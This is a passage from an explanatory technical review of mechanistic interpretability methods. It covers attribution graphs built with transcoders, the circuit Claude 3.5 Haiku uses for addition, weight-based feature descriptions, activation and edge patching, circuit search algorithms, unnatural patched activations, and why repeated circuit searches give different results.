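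2. Add error terms. On the chosen prompt, the researcher calculates the gap between each block's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and adds the gap back as a fixed quantity. The rebuilt model now gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
3. Freeze attention and normalisation. The researcher keeps each head's attention pattern, and the factor by which the network rescales the stream, at the values they had on the prompt. Everything between one feature's output and the next feature's input is now linear.
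4. Calculate the edges. Each edge is the source's activation times the weight of its connection to the target, $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$.
5. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output.

In step 4, $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight plus the weight of every route through the frozen attention heads. A source with an activation of 3 and a total weight of 0.2 contributes 0.6 to the target. Tokens and error terms also have edges to features. All the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the nonlinearity, but only in the rebuilt model.

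Pruning has to count indirect influence, since a feature may matter only through other features. Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and scale those entering each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ is the resulting table, $A^2$ gives the strength of two-step paths, $A^3$ that of three-step paths, and so on. The total is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, but hundreds of nodes can remain. Researchers then group similar features by hand, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that could do this well enough.

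The type of transcoder also affects the result. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes input at one layer and can add to the output of the MLP block in that layer and every later one. The virtual weight from one feature to a later feature uses the sum of the first feature's decoder vectors for the layers in between. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders had a path of seven features, all for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. The average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 3.7 with ordinary transcoders.

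The shorter, cross-layer graph is easier to read, but it may describe the network less accurately. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the shorter graph can't show. If the model works that way, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism even though it leads to the same answer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the clearest published graphs covers the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Addition suits the method because there are only 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature's activation on all of them instead of guessing its meaning from samples of text. They had still mislabelled some features at first. They thought one responded to any sum ending in 5, but it responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

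The graph has several parallel paths. One handles the last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate the 6-plus-9 feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path handles rough size and leads from features for numbers near 30 and near 59 to a feature for sums near 92. The paths then combine to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The model needs intermediate features for particular combinations of numbers, like the one in the 6-plus-9 step, because a feature for "the sum is 5" can't arise in a single step. A feature's input is a sum of one term for each number being added, so its input on 1+4 plus its input on 2+3 must equal its input on 1+3 plus its input on 2+4. If the feature is active on the first two problems, which both give 5, it must also be active on at least one of the other two, which give 4 and 6.

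To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues changed groups of features in the real model, setting each feature to the negative of its original value. Suppressing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path and left the size path mostly intact. The model then answered 98, which has the last digit of 9+9. Suppressing the size features had the opposite effect, leaving the last-digit path active. Suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

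These checks are weaker than they look. Setting features to zero often changed the output too little, so the researchers used negative values, and they typically chose the range of layers where the change had the most effect. They also kept attention frozen. Under these conditions, a direct edge in the graph is almost certain to pass, because the experiment repeats the multiplication that produced the edge. The experiment is a real test only of whether the effects continue beyond the first step, and here they continued through to the answer.

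Ameisen and colleagues then used virtual weights to extend the account beyond one problem. They kept only features active on at least ten of the 10,000 problems, which removed most of the interference without using TWERA. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for sums ending in 5 receive input from the 6-plus-9 feature and from a similar one for 7 plus 8.

### How often the graphs are usable

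Few prompts give results as clear as those for addition. According to Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a set of notes on the Anthropic research, only about 25% of prompts give satisfying insight. Ameisen and colleagues also tested replacing the MLP blocks with the features, without error terms. In the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time, on a test set that excluded easy tokens and tokens the original got wrong.

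The error terms can hide what a researcher wants to know. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malware using scrambled spelling, it refused, but they could not trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. A rebuilt model that matches the original's output on one prompt may also use different mechanisms. When the researchers disturbed both models in the same way, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match) but diverged over further layers.

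Frozen attention causes a different kind of failure. Given a passage about "Aunt Sally" that ends with "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph correctly shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model took information from that token because "Aunt" came before it. A graph for the IOI sentence would probably have the same gap, since the main question there is why the model copies "Mary" and not "John".

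The QK matrix contains the missing information, but it is harder to use because an attention score depends on both the query token and the key token, so researchers have to attribute it to pairs of features. With 235 active features at each token, a single score can involve about 55,000 pairs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added these pairwise attributions to attribution graphs.

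According to Neuronpedia, a platform for exploring model features, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method. Hanna and Ameisen used it on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. For "Someone who handles financial records is", the graph of the 14-billion-parameter model contained features for "accountant" that promoted the word "an". Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely. On prompts where models had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the features by five made "an" more likely, but multiplying random features did not. These results are better evidence than a plausible-looking graph, because the random features show the effect of an arbitrary change.

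A failure to find features by this method is harder to interpret. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that Qwen-3 models use to store and retrieve facts from conversations. In the smallest model, ablating the top ten features for extracting facts or answering from them had almost the same effect as ablating random features, yet the model answered 34% of the test questions correctly. They limit their claim to the MLP blocks with attention held fixed. The mechanism may therefore lie in the attention patterns, or it may involve more features than they ablated.

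### Describing features from their weights

Weights can also help label features, which researchers usually do with activations. WeightLens, a method from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, compares a feature's encoder vector with the vectors for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the tokens that stand out. It also finds earlier features with unusually large virtual weights to this one and adds their tokens to the candidates. Finally, it runs the model on each candidate and discards any token that doesn't activate the feature. This last step uses activations, but the method needs neither a text dataset nor a language model to write the description.

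Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens descriptions with descriptions based on activations, using about 250 features per layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. The WeightLens descriptions were generally clearer, and text written to fit them activated the features more reliably. The activation-based descriptions did better on purity, which measures whether a feature stays inactive on text that doesn't fit its description. A correct list of tokens can still miss other contexts that activate the feature, which lowers purity.

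WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining features mostly depend on context. Descriptions based on activations were also poor for these features, so the use of weights doesn't fully explain the low coverage.

CircuitLens, the second method, is for features that depend on context. It starts from texts that activate the feature and uses the attention heads' weights and attention patterns to find which earlier words contributed. It then hides the other words, groups the texts by the components involved, and has a language model describe each group. One feature in layer 21 activates on words such as "on", which reveals little about its purpose. Tracing its effect on the output showed that it promotes phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

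CircuitLens, using 24 million tokens of text, was competitive with an activation-based method that used 2.3 billion, though it also did best with the larger dataset. Another language model scored all these comparisons. Every method scored low on whether changing a feature altered the output as its description implied. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute the low scores to redundancy, since one transcoder feature seldom has much effect alone.

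### Networks with more readable weights

Researchers can train a network to have weights that are easier to read, instead of interpreting those of an ordinary network. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described transformers trained with most of their weights held at zero. This left few connections, so the circuits for particular tasks were small enough to read directly.

Turner and colleagues report that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable, although larger models offer a better trade-off. Drori, who repeated the approach in 2026, recovered some of the lost capability by pairing a sparse core with a dense output layer, but also found that the small circuits could be unfaithful to what the model computes. Developers have to train these sparse models specially, so studying one doesn't reveal the circuits of a model already in use.

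In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether single weights in these models have a recognisable role. They set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at what those places had in common, such as a particular set of numbers or a quotation mark before a word.

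To score a guess, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied. If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010, and keeping it only where the function applies raises the loss by 0.002, the function recovers 80% of the weight's effect. They also tested the opposite function by keeping the weight only where the original function did not apply, which should recover very little. A weight passed if its function recovered at least 75% of the effect, the opposite function recovered at most 25%, and the function applied to no more than half of the text. The strictest measure required the result to hold reliably across ten new pieces of text.

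| Model | Weights that passed on the original text | Weights that passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

All figures are shares of the nonzero weights sampled from the MLP blocks. Drori's two models make the fairest comparison, because they share an architecture and differ in sparsity. In the dense models, nearly all the apparent successes disappeared on new text, so a description's fit to the examples it was based on is weak evidence that it is right.

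Most weights failed the test even in the sparse models. About a quarter of those with the largest effects passed. A passing description explains only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. The test also relies on ablation as well as on weights.

Parameter decomposition leaves the original network as it is, so it costs no capability. It splits the trained weight matrices into components that add up to the original. In the simplest form,

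$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

where each component $c$ responds to one direction in its input, $v_c$, and writes one direction to its output, $u_c$. Many sets of components give the same sum, so the method has to choose among them. Turner and colleagues describe the criteria in Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, from 2025. The components should add up to the original weights, few should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses components of the form above and estimates which ones matter by ablating them at random. Later work extended it to small transformers, including GPT-2.

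Unlike transcoders, the approach could handle attention heads and MLP blocks in the same way. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim worry that the components might reflect the criteria used to find them instead of the network's own computation. The approach also doesn't remove interference, because the components still communicate through the residual stream. Turner and colleagues expect the virtual weights between them to include similarly misleading connections.

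## Evidence from interventions

In the earlier example of units A, B and C, overwriting B's value shows whether the network computes C from A or from B. On the second input, A is 2, B is 4 and C is 12. If a researcher sets B to 2 and leaves A alone, C falls to 6 in the network that computes it as three times B and stays at 12 in the network that computes it as six times A.

### The effect of one component

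Activation patching applies this idea to a real network. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe, it takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean input and saves every activation, then does the same with the corrupt input. In the third run the model processes the clean input again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with its value from the corrupt run and lets everything after it recompute. The effect of component $e$ is

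$$S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x_{\text{corr}})) - Y(x, M_e(x))$$

where $Y$ is the output measure, $x$ is the clean input, and $M_e(x)$ and $M_e(x_{\text{corr}})$ are the component's activations on the clean and corrupt inputs.

Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean input and −1.0 on the corrupt one, a total change of −4.0. With the component patched, the logit difference is 1.0, so the component's effect is 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0, half of the total change.

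The formula comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the natural indirect effect, and the part that does not. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) equate the patching score with the natural indirect effect. In their account, the score can vary a great deal from one pair of inputs to the next, so it is not a fixed property of the component.

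The score also depends on which input the rest of the network is processing. A researcher can reverse the experiment by running the corrupt input and restoring one component's clean activation. This is called denoising, and the original version is called noising. If denoising raises the logit difference from −1.0 to 2.0, the component now seems to carry three quarters of the effect. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the gap between the two results measures an interaction between the component and the rest of the network. They count a helpful component as positive, so the example becomes

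$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{3}_{\text{denoising}} + \underbrace{(-1)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

A negative interaction means the component matters less when everything else is working normally, for instance because another component does the same job.

Noising and denoising can rank the same head very differently. In GPT-2 small, one head that copies the right name on IOI has a denoising score of 2.575, the highest of all 144 heads, but a noising score of only 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The opposite happens with nine heads that help the model detect that a name has occurred twice. Noising ranks all nine among the top 26, while denoising ranks only one of them there. Restoring the signal for a repeated name probably does little because the corrupt sentences contain three unrelated names, so the later heads have no right answer to copy.

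Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction disappears if the rest of the network responds linearly, and that its possible size shrinks as the clean and corrupt activations get closer. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.919 when the corrupt sentence only swapped a name and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15 with unrelated names. Swapping a name gives more consistent scores but hides some components that detect repetition, as described in the first section.

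### Nodes, edges and paths

Patching a node changes everything downstream of it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) calls the result the total effect and contrasts it with the direct effect, which researchers measure by patching a single edge. Suppose an early component has the value 1, a later one doubles it, and the output adds the two values to get 3. On the corrupt input, the early component's value is 0. Patching the early component to 0 lowers the output to 0, a total effect of 3. Patching only the edge from the early component to the output lowers the output to 2, a direct effect of 1.

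| What the researcher patches | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The early component (node) | 0 | −3 |
| Its direct connection to the output (edge) | 2 | −1 |
| Its route through the later component (path) | 1 | −2 |

Edge patching is possible in a transformer because the residual stream is a sum. The researcher subtracts the source's clean output from the target's input and adds the source's corrupt output, without editing any other component's input. Path patching does this along a chosen route, recomputing the components on the route and keeping everything else at its clean value. The edge and path effects in the table add up to the node effect only because this small network is linear.

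The distinction also matters when researchers test a circuit of selected edges. Some researchers keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including edges that the search had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### Choosing the replacement value

Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with another value, and the choice of value determines what the ablation measures. In the table below, a component adds its activation directly to the logit difference. The activation is 5 on the clean input, 4 on the corrupt input and 3 on average over a reference set.

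| Ablation | Replacement | Question | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | What if the component contributed nothing? | −5 |
| Mean | 3 | What if it contributed its usual amount whatever the input? | −2 |
| Resampled | 4 | What if it responded as it does to this other input? | −1 |

Activation patching with a corrupt input is a form of resample ablation. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives how it differs from zero ablation in an idealised network whose components add independently. If a component has value $\alpha(x)$ and affects the output with weight $\beta$, patching changes the output by $\beta(\alpha(x_{\text{corr}}) - \alpha(x))$ and zero ablation changes it by $-\beta\alpha(x)$. A component that always has the value 5 therefore has no effect under patching and a large one under zero ablation. Both results are right. Later layers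 may need the constant 5 to work, but it can't explain why the model chose Mary over John.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average. This keeps the constant part of the output, but the average may be a value the component never takes. For example, if a component is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, its average is 0. Some researchers instead search for the replacement that disturbs the model's output least. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that studies often leave the choice of replacement implicit even though their results depend on it.

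### From exact scores to gradients

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component or edge. Méloux and colleagues estimate that it takes two forward runs per edge and input, or 6.4 million runs for GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges and 100 inputs. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues count about 3.9 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a model from Meta for writing code. At the same rate, scoring them on 100 inputs would take about 775 million runs.

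Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It needs two forward runs and one backward run in total, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026). The version for edges is EAP. Take an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, where $h_v$ is the input to $v$, $a_u$ is the clean output of $u$ and $\tilde{a}_u$ is its corrupt output. Patching the edge changes $h_v$ by $\tilde{a}_u - a_u$. For a small change, the effect on the output measure $L$ is approximately the change multiplied by the slope:

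$$L(h_v + \tilde{a}_u - a_u) - L(h_v) \approx (\tilde{a}_u - a_u)^\top \nabla_{h_v} L$$

One backward run gives the slope $\nabla_{h_v} L$ at every component's input, so each edge then needs only one dot product.

Estimating an effect by multiplying the slope by the change in activation can be inaccurate when the change is large. Let $f(a) = \text{ReLU}(a - 1)$, which is zero up to $a = 1$ and then rises with a slope of 1. If $a$ goes from 2 to 0, $f$ falls from 1 to 0, an exact change of −1. The slope at 2 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (0 − 2) = −2, twice the true size. If $a$ goes from 0 to 2, $f$ rises by 1, but the slope at 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero and misses the effect.

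EAP-IG averages the slope at $m$ points $z_1, \dots, z_m$ between the clean and corrupt states:

$$(\tilde{a}_u - a_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{h_v} L(z_k)$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for the half of the path above $a = 1$ and 0 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5, and 0.5 × (−2) = −1, the exact answer. Averaging over only a few points leaves some error. With the five points 2, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4, the average slope is 0.6 and the estimate is −1.2.

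The average is exact here because the path changes only the value whose effect is being measured. One version of EAP-IG instead moves the model's input from clean to corrupt in steps and reruns the network at each one. This changes every component together, so the score for a single edge is still an estimate. But Bayat Makou and colleagues report that this version had the best average performance on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery methods.

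*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) shows how badly one-point estimates can fail. Across five training runs of a small transformer, the correlation between the estimated and measured effects of patching ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 and was negative in three runs. Integrated gradients matched the measured effects of mean ablation, apart from the error caused by using a limited number of steps. That match is a mathematical identity, as the paper points out, so it confirms the arithmetic but isn't separate evidence about the mechanism.

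### Searching for a circuit

Scores for single edges don't determine a circuit, because edges can matter in combination. If two edges carry the same signal and either is enough to produce the behaviour, patching just one of them shows no effect. A method that keeps the highest-scoring edges, as EAP does, would drop both and break the behaviour.

ACDC, the 2023 algorithm that removes edges whose effect falls below a set threshold, avoids this mistake. It tests edges one at a time, working backwards from the output, and leaves earlier removals in place. It would remove the first of the two edges but keep the second, which matters once the first is gone. But which edge survives depends on the order of testing, and the search is greedy, so it never reconsiders a removed edge. The number of steps is also proportional to the number of edges.

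Large interactions do occur. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues patched all 26 heads of the published IOI circuit, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they patched all 144 heads, including those 26, it fell by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model while the circuit is intact (patching them lowers the logit difference by 1.44), but push it towards the wrong name once the circuit is patched.

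Edge Pruning, the method that Bhaskar and colleagues propose, considers all the edges together. It gives each edge from $j$ to $i$ a mask $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, and computes the output of component $i$ as

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_j z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\Big)$$

where $y_j$ is the source's output inside the masked network and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its corrupt output. A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 patches it. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the masks to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing most masks towards zero. At the end, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

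Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three methods on IOI sentences from 30 templates, using circuits with about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges, or roughly 1,100. A lower KL divergence is better:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

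Choosing between the two names at random would score 0.69, so the circuits from ACDC and EAP did worse than guessing. The differences were much smaller on easier tasks, such as IOI sentences from a single template. Bhaskar and colleagues tested EAP with the gradient taken at a single point, so the table doesn't show how learned masks compare with EAP-IG.

Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B on logic problems such as "(not False) and True", using 32 high-end graphics processors. When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges answered 79.25% of the problems correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. These circuits contain less than 0.04% of the model's edges. Despite the similar accuracies, each circuit gave a different answer from the full model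 on roughly one problem in ten. They also warn that a circuit could match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

*IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) learns masks without corrupt inputs, so researchers don't have to write them for the search. It mixes each activation $h_i$ with random noise $\epsilon_i$ that has the mean and variance of that component's ordinary activations, giving $\hat{h}_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1 - \lambda_i)\epsilon_i$. Training keeps the output close to the original while limiting how much information gets through, and the components that end up with the least noise form the circuit. Bian and colleagues still used corrupt inputs to evaluate the results.

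On IOI, IBCircuit reached a higher logit difference than ACDC when circuits had few heads. On the task of completing a year range, it did worse than ACDC when circuits had fewer than about 70 heads, possibly because that task has many right answers. When circuits were made of edges instead of heads, it outperformed ACDC and EAP on both tasks. In GPT-2 XL, it achieved a better logit difference than EAP with circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges. These circuits contain only 1.5–3% of the model's 2.2 million edges, but that is still far too many for a person to read.

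All these searches start again for each new behaviour. Khadka trained a single program by reinforcement learning to remove edges on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small, then tried it on seven others. After brief further training, it found circuits of 290 to 700 edges for those seven, with faithfulness between 0.89 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. It did not match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or computation. It chose only from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest, so it could not recover an edge that EAP-IG missed.

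### Patched activations the network never produces

Every method in this section assumes that a network with overwritten activations still works as it normally does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that this assumption often fails. Suppose a component's activation has two numbers, and its natural values fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Patching the second number of (0, 1) into (1, 0) combines two natural values into (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that patching single coordinates will eventually produce such points unless the natural values fill a box aligned with the coordinates.

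Three methods also produced unnatural activations in practice. One adds the average difference in activations between two groups of inputs, another replaces activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and the third, distributed alignment search (DAS), uses training to find directions whose replacement changes the answer. Many of these changes are harmless because later layers don't respond to the directions in which the activation has moved. Others could activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that does nothing on natural inputs of the kind being studied.

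Grant and colleagues built a small network to show how an intervention could mislead a researcher. The network sorts four inputs into classes A and B using three ReLU units. Adding the average difference between the classes makes it classify both B inputs as A. For one of them, the whole score for A comes from the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural inputs. A researcher who looked only at the classifications could think they had confirmed what distinguishes the classes.

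One safeguard is to measure how far a patched activation lies from natural ones. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. It flags any distance above 2, and labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. This rule looks too crude. If an activation has 768 numbers with a roughly bell-shaped distribution, natural activations already lie about 28 from the centre, so a threshold of 2 would flag nearly all of them unless the library rescales the distance. Effect size doesn't distinguish harmful patches from informative ones either, since patching an important component also produces a large effect.

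Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested such safeguards by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen switched them off to find which interventions had depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at identifying interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. These interventions tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did.

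An alternative method limits each downstream neuron to its range on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. This worked well when a pathway pushed individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

Methods that optimise the intervention are the most vulnerable to this problem. When distributed alignment search (DAS) was trained on the pronoun task in models with planted pathways that pushed neurons out of their normal range, 81–100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty for unnatural downstream activity reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, but also lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%.

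The results for unmodified models are more reassuring. Among successful standard interventions, at most 0.8% relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range, and no ordinary activation patches did. The exception was a restricted form of DAS in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement showed signs of a hidden pathway. But the check has a serious weakness. In the models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of those with unnatural combinations.

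A hidden pathway does no harm if a researcher wants only to show that changing a direction controls the model's answer, but it could lead to a wrong conclusion about how the network normally computes that answer. Bhaskar and colleagues argue that replacing an edge's signal with its value from a corrupt input, instead of zero, keeps the summed activations natural. The network does produce each signal, but the circle example shows that a mixture of natural values can still be unnatural. Liu and Chen's ordinary patches avoid much of this problem because they replace the whole residual stream at one token with its value on another input. Their experiments do not cover circuits of selected edges, where each component receives its own mixture of clean and corrupt signals.

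## Why repeated measurements give different circuits

Two searches for the circuit behind one behaviour in the same neural network often return different sets of edges. This happens even though researchers can read every activation and weight exactly, and running the network again on the same input gives the same values. In neuroscience, by contrast, repeated recordings of the same brain cell differ slightly because electrodes pick up noise.

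There are four possible origins of the variation:

- Researchers test a sample of inputs, and an edge's average effect differs from sample to sample.
- Gradient methods such as EAP and EAP-IG only approximate the effect of patching an edge.
- Analysts choose different settings, such as the value that replaces an activation.
- The network may use different mechanisms for different inputs, even when a person would call them the same task.

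### How much the circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues treat a circuit as a statistical estimate that another sample would change. They studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, the base model and one trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, subject–verb agreement and completing a year range. Their search scored edges with EAP-IG, took the 30 with the highest scores, and added more until the edges formed a path from the input to the output. Most of the finished circuits had fewer than 30 edges, presumably because the search drops edges that don't lead to the output.

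The search was repeated on bootstrap resamples of the original dataset, on newly generated datasets, and with reworded prompts. The bootstrap is a standard way to estimate sampling error from a single dataset. Each of the 100 resamples was drawn at random from the original inputs, with repeats allowed, and was as large as the original dataset. A typical resample leaves out about 37% of the inputs and includes others more than once.

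The Jaccard index measures how similar two circuits are by dividing the number of edges they share by the number that appear in either. The mean index was 0.561 under the bootstrap, 0.790 on fresh datasets and 0.799 under rewording. Two circuits of the same size share about 72% of their edges at an index of 0.561, and about 88% at 0.790.

The averages hide large differences between models and tasks. In the table below, error is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone makes a different prediction from the full model.

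| Model and task | Bootstrap: overlap | Bootstrap: error | Fresh data: overlap | Fresh data: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Llama, IOI | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Llama, agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama, year range | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Llama-Instruct, IOI | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
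| Llama-Instruct, agreement | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Llama-Instruct, year range | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Four of the eight bootstrap rows have errors of 0.66 or more. Those circuits disagree with the model on most inputs, so their instability is weak evidence of how much good circuits vary. But high error doesn't explain all of the instability, because the year-range circuits have errors of about 0.2 and overlaps of only 0.33 and 0.42.

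Bootstrap resamples agree much less than fresh datasets, which is odd. When a method averages each edge's score over the inputs, statistical theory predicts about the same spread in both cases, provided the datasets have the same size and makeup. These datasets probably did not, since Méloux and colleagues appear to have taken their original IOI sentences from one earlier study and generated the fresh ones with code from another. In the base Llama model, the error was 0.66 with the original sentences and 0.15 with the fresh ones. The gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is therefore weak evidence about the effect of resampling.

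The rewording average also isn't quite comparable, because it omits subject–verb agreement. On the five combinations of model and task that all three tests cover, the mean overlaps are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for fresh data and 0.80 for rewording.

### Edges near the cut-off

Méloux and colleagues also measured how much an edge's effect varies from one input to the next, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean). It was about 0.5 for exact patching and above 1 for EAP. Exact patching involves no approximation, so the 0.5 reflects real differences in how much an edge matters on different inputs.

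A coefficient of 1 sounds alarming, but the search ranks edges by their averages, which are much steadier than single scores. With 100 inputs, the standard error of the average is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{100}} = 0.1$$

or 10% of the average itself. An edge whose average is twice the cut-off would be five standard errors above it, and would appear in practically every resample.

Edges close to the cut-off are selected much less consistently. Suppose a circuit has room for only one of two edges, whose average effects are 1.00 and 0.95. If each average has a standard error of about 0.1 and the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 0.14, nearly three times the difference itself. The weaker edge would then be selected in about 36% of resamples.

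Near ties like this could account for much of the instability. Suppose a circuit has 20 edges, of which nine are always selected and the other eleven are drawn from 22 almost equal candidates. On average, two resamples would share 14.5 of the 25.5 edges that appear in either, an overlap of 0.57. That is about the bootstrap average, even though the nine strongest edges never change.

Counting how often each edge appears would distinguish this case from one in which the whole circuit changes. Méloux and colleagues did this for 330 circuits from GPT-2 small, varying the settings as well as the data. Only 464 of the network's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. About half of those were in at least 10% of the circuits, and only a handful were in more than 80%. This is far from random, since two random sets of 30 edges would share an average of 0.03 edges. The counts fit a small core with many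 interchangeable edges around it, though the changes in settings must account for some of the variation.

Near ties also complicate the threshold that Méloux and colleagues propose for a stable circuit, a mean Jaccard index of 0.8, because each replaced edge lowers the index more in a smaller circuit. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit gives 5/7, or 0.71, which fails, while replacing two in a 20-edge circuit gives 18/22, or 0.82, which passes. The perfect score for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement comes from a circuit with a single edge.

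A stable circuit can also be wrong. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, the researchers added random noise to the encoded words instead of patching in values from a corrupt input. More noise generally made the circuits less stable and less accurate. Above a certain noise level, though, the circuits became more stable again but still reproduced the model's behavior poorly.

### Error from the gradients

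EAP has a higher coefficient of variation than exact patching. On IOI, this was because EAP generally underestimated both the mean and the standard deviation of an edge's effect, but underestimated the mean by a larger proportion. For example, an edge whose true effect has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 might get EAP scores with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Adding inputs would make the estimate converge to 0.3 instead of 1.0.

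Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a better estimate called conductance-based EAP, or CEAP. Like the version of EAP-IG that moves the input from corrupt to clean in steps, it measures the slope of the output at each step. EAP-IG then multiplies the average slope by the total change in the activation. CEAP multiplies each slope by the change in the activation during that step and adds up the results:

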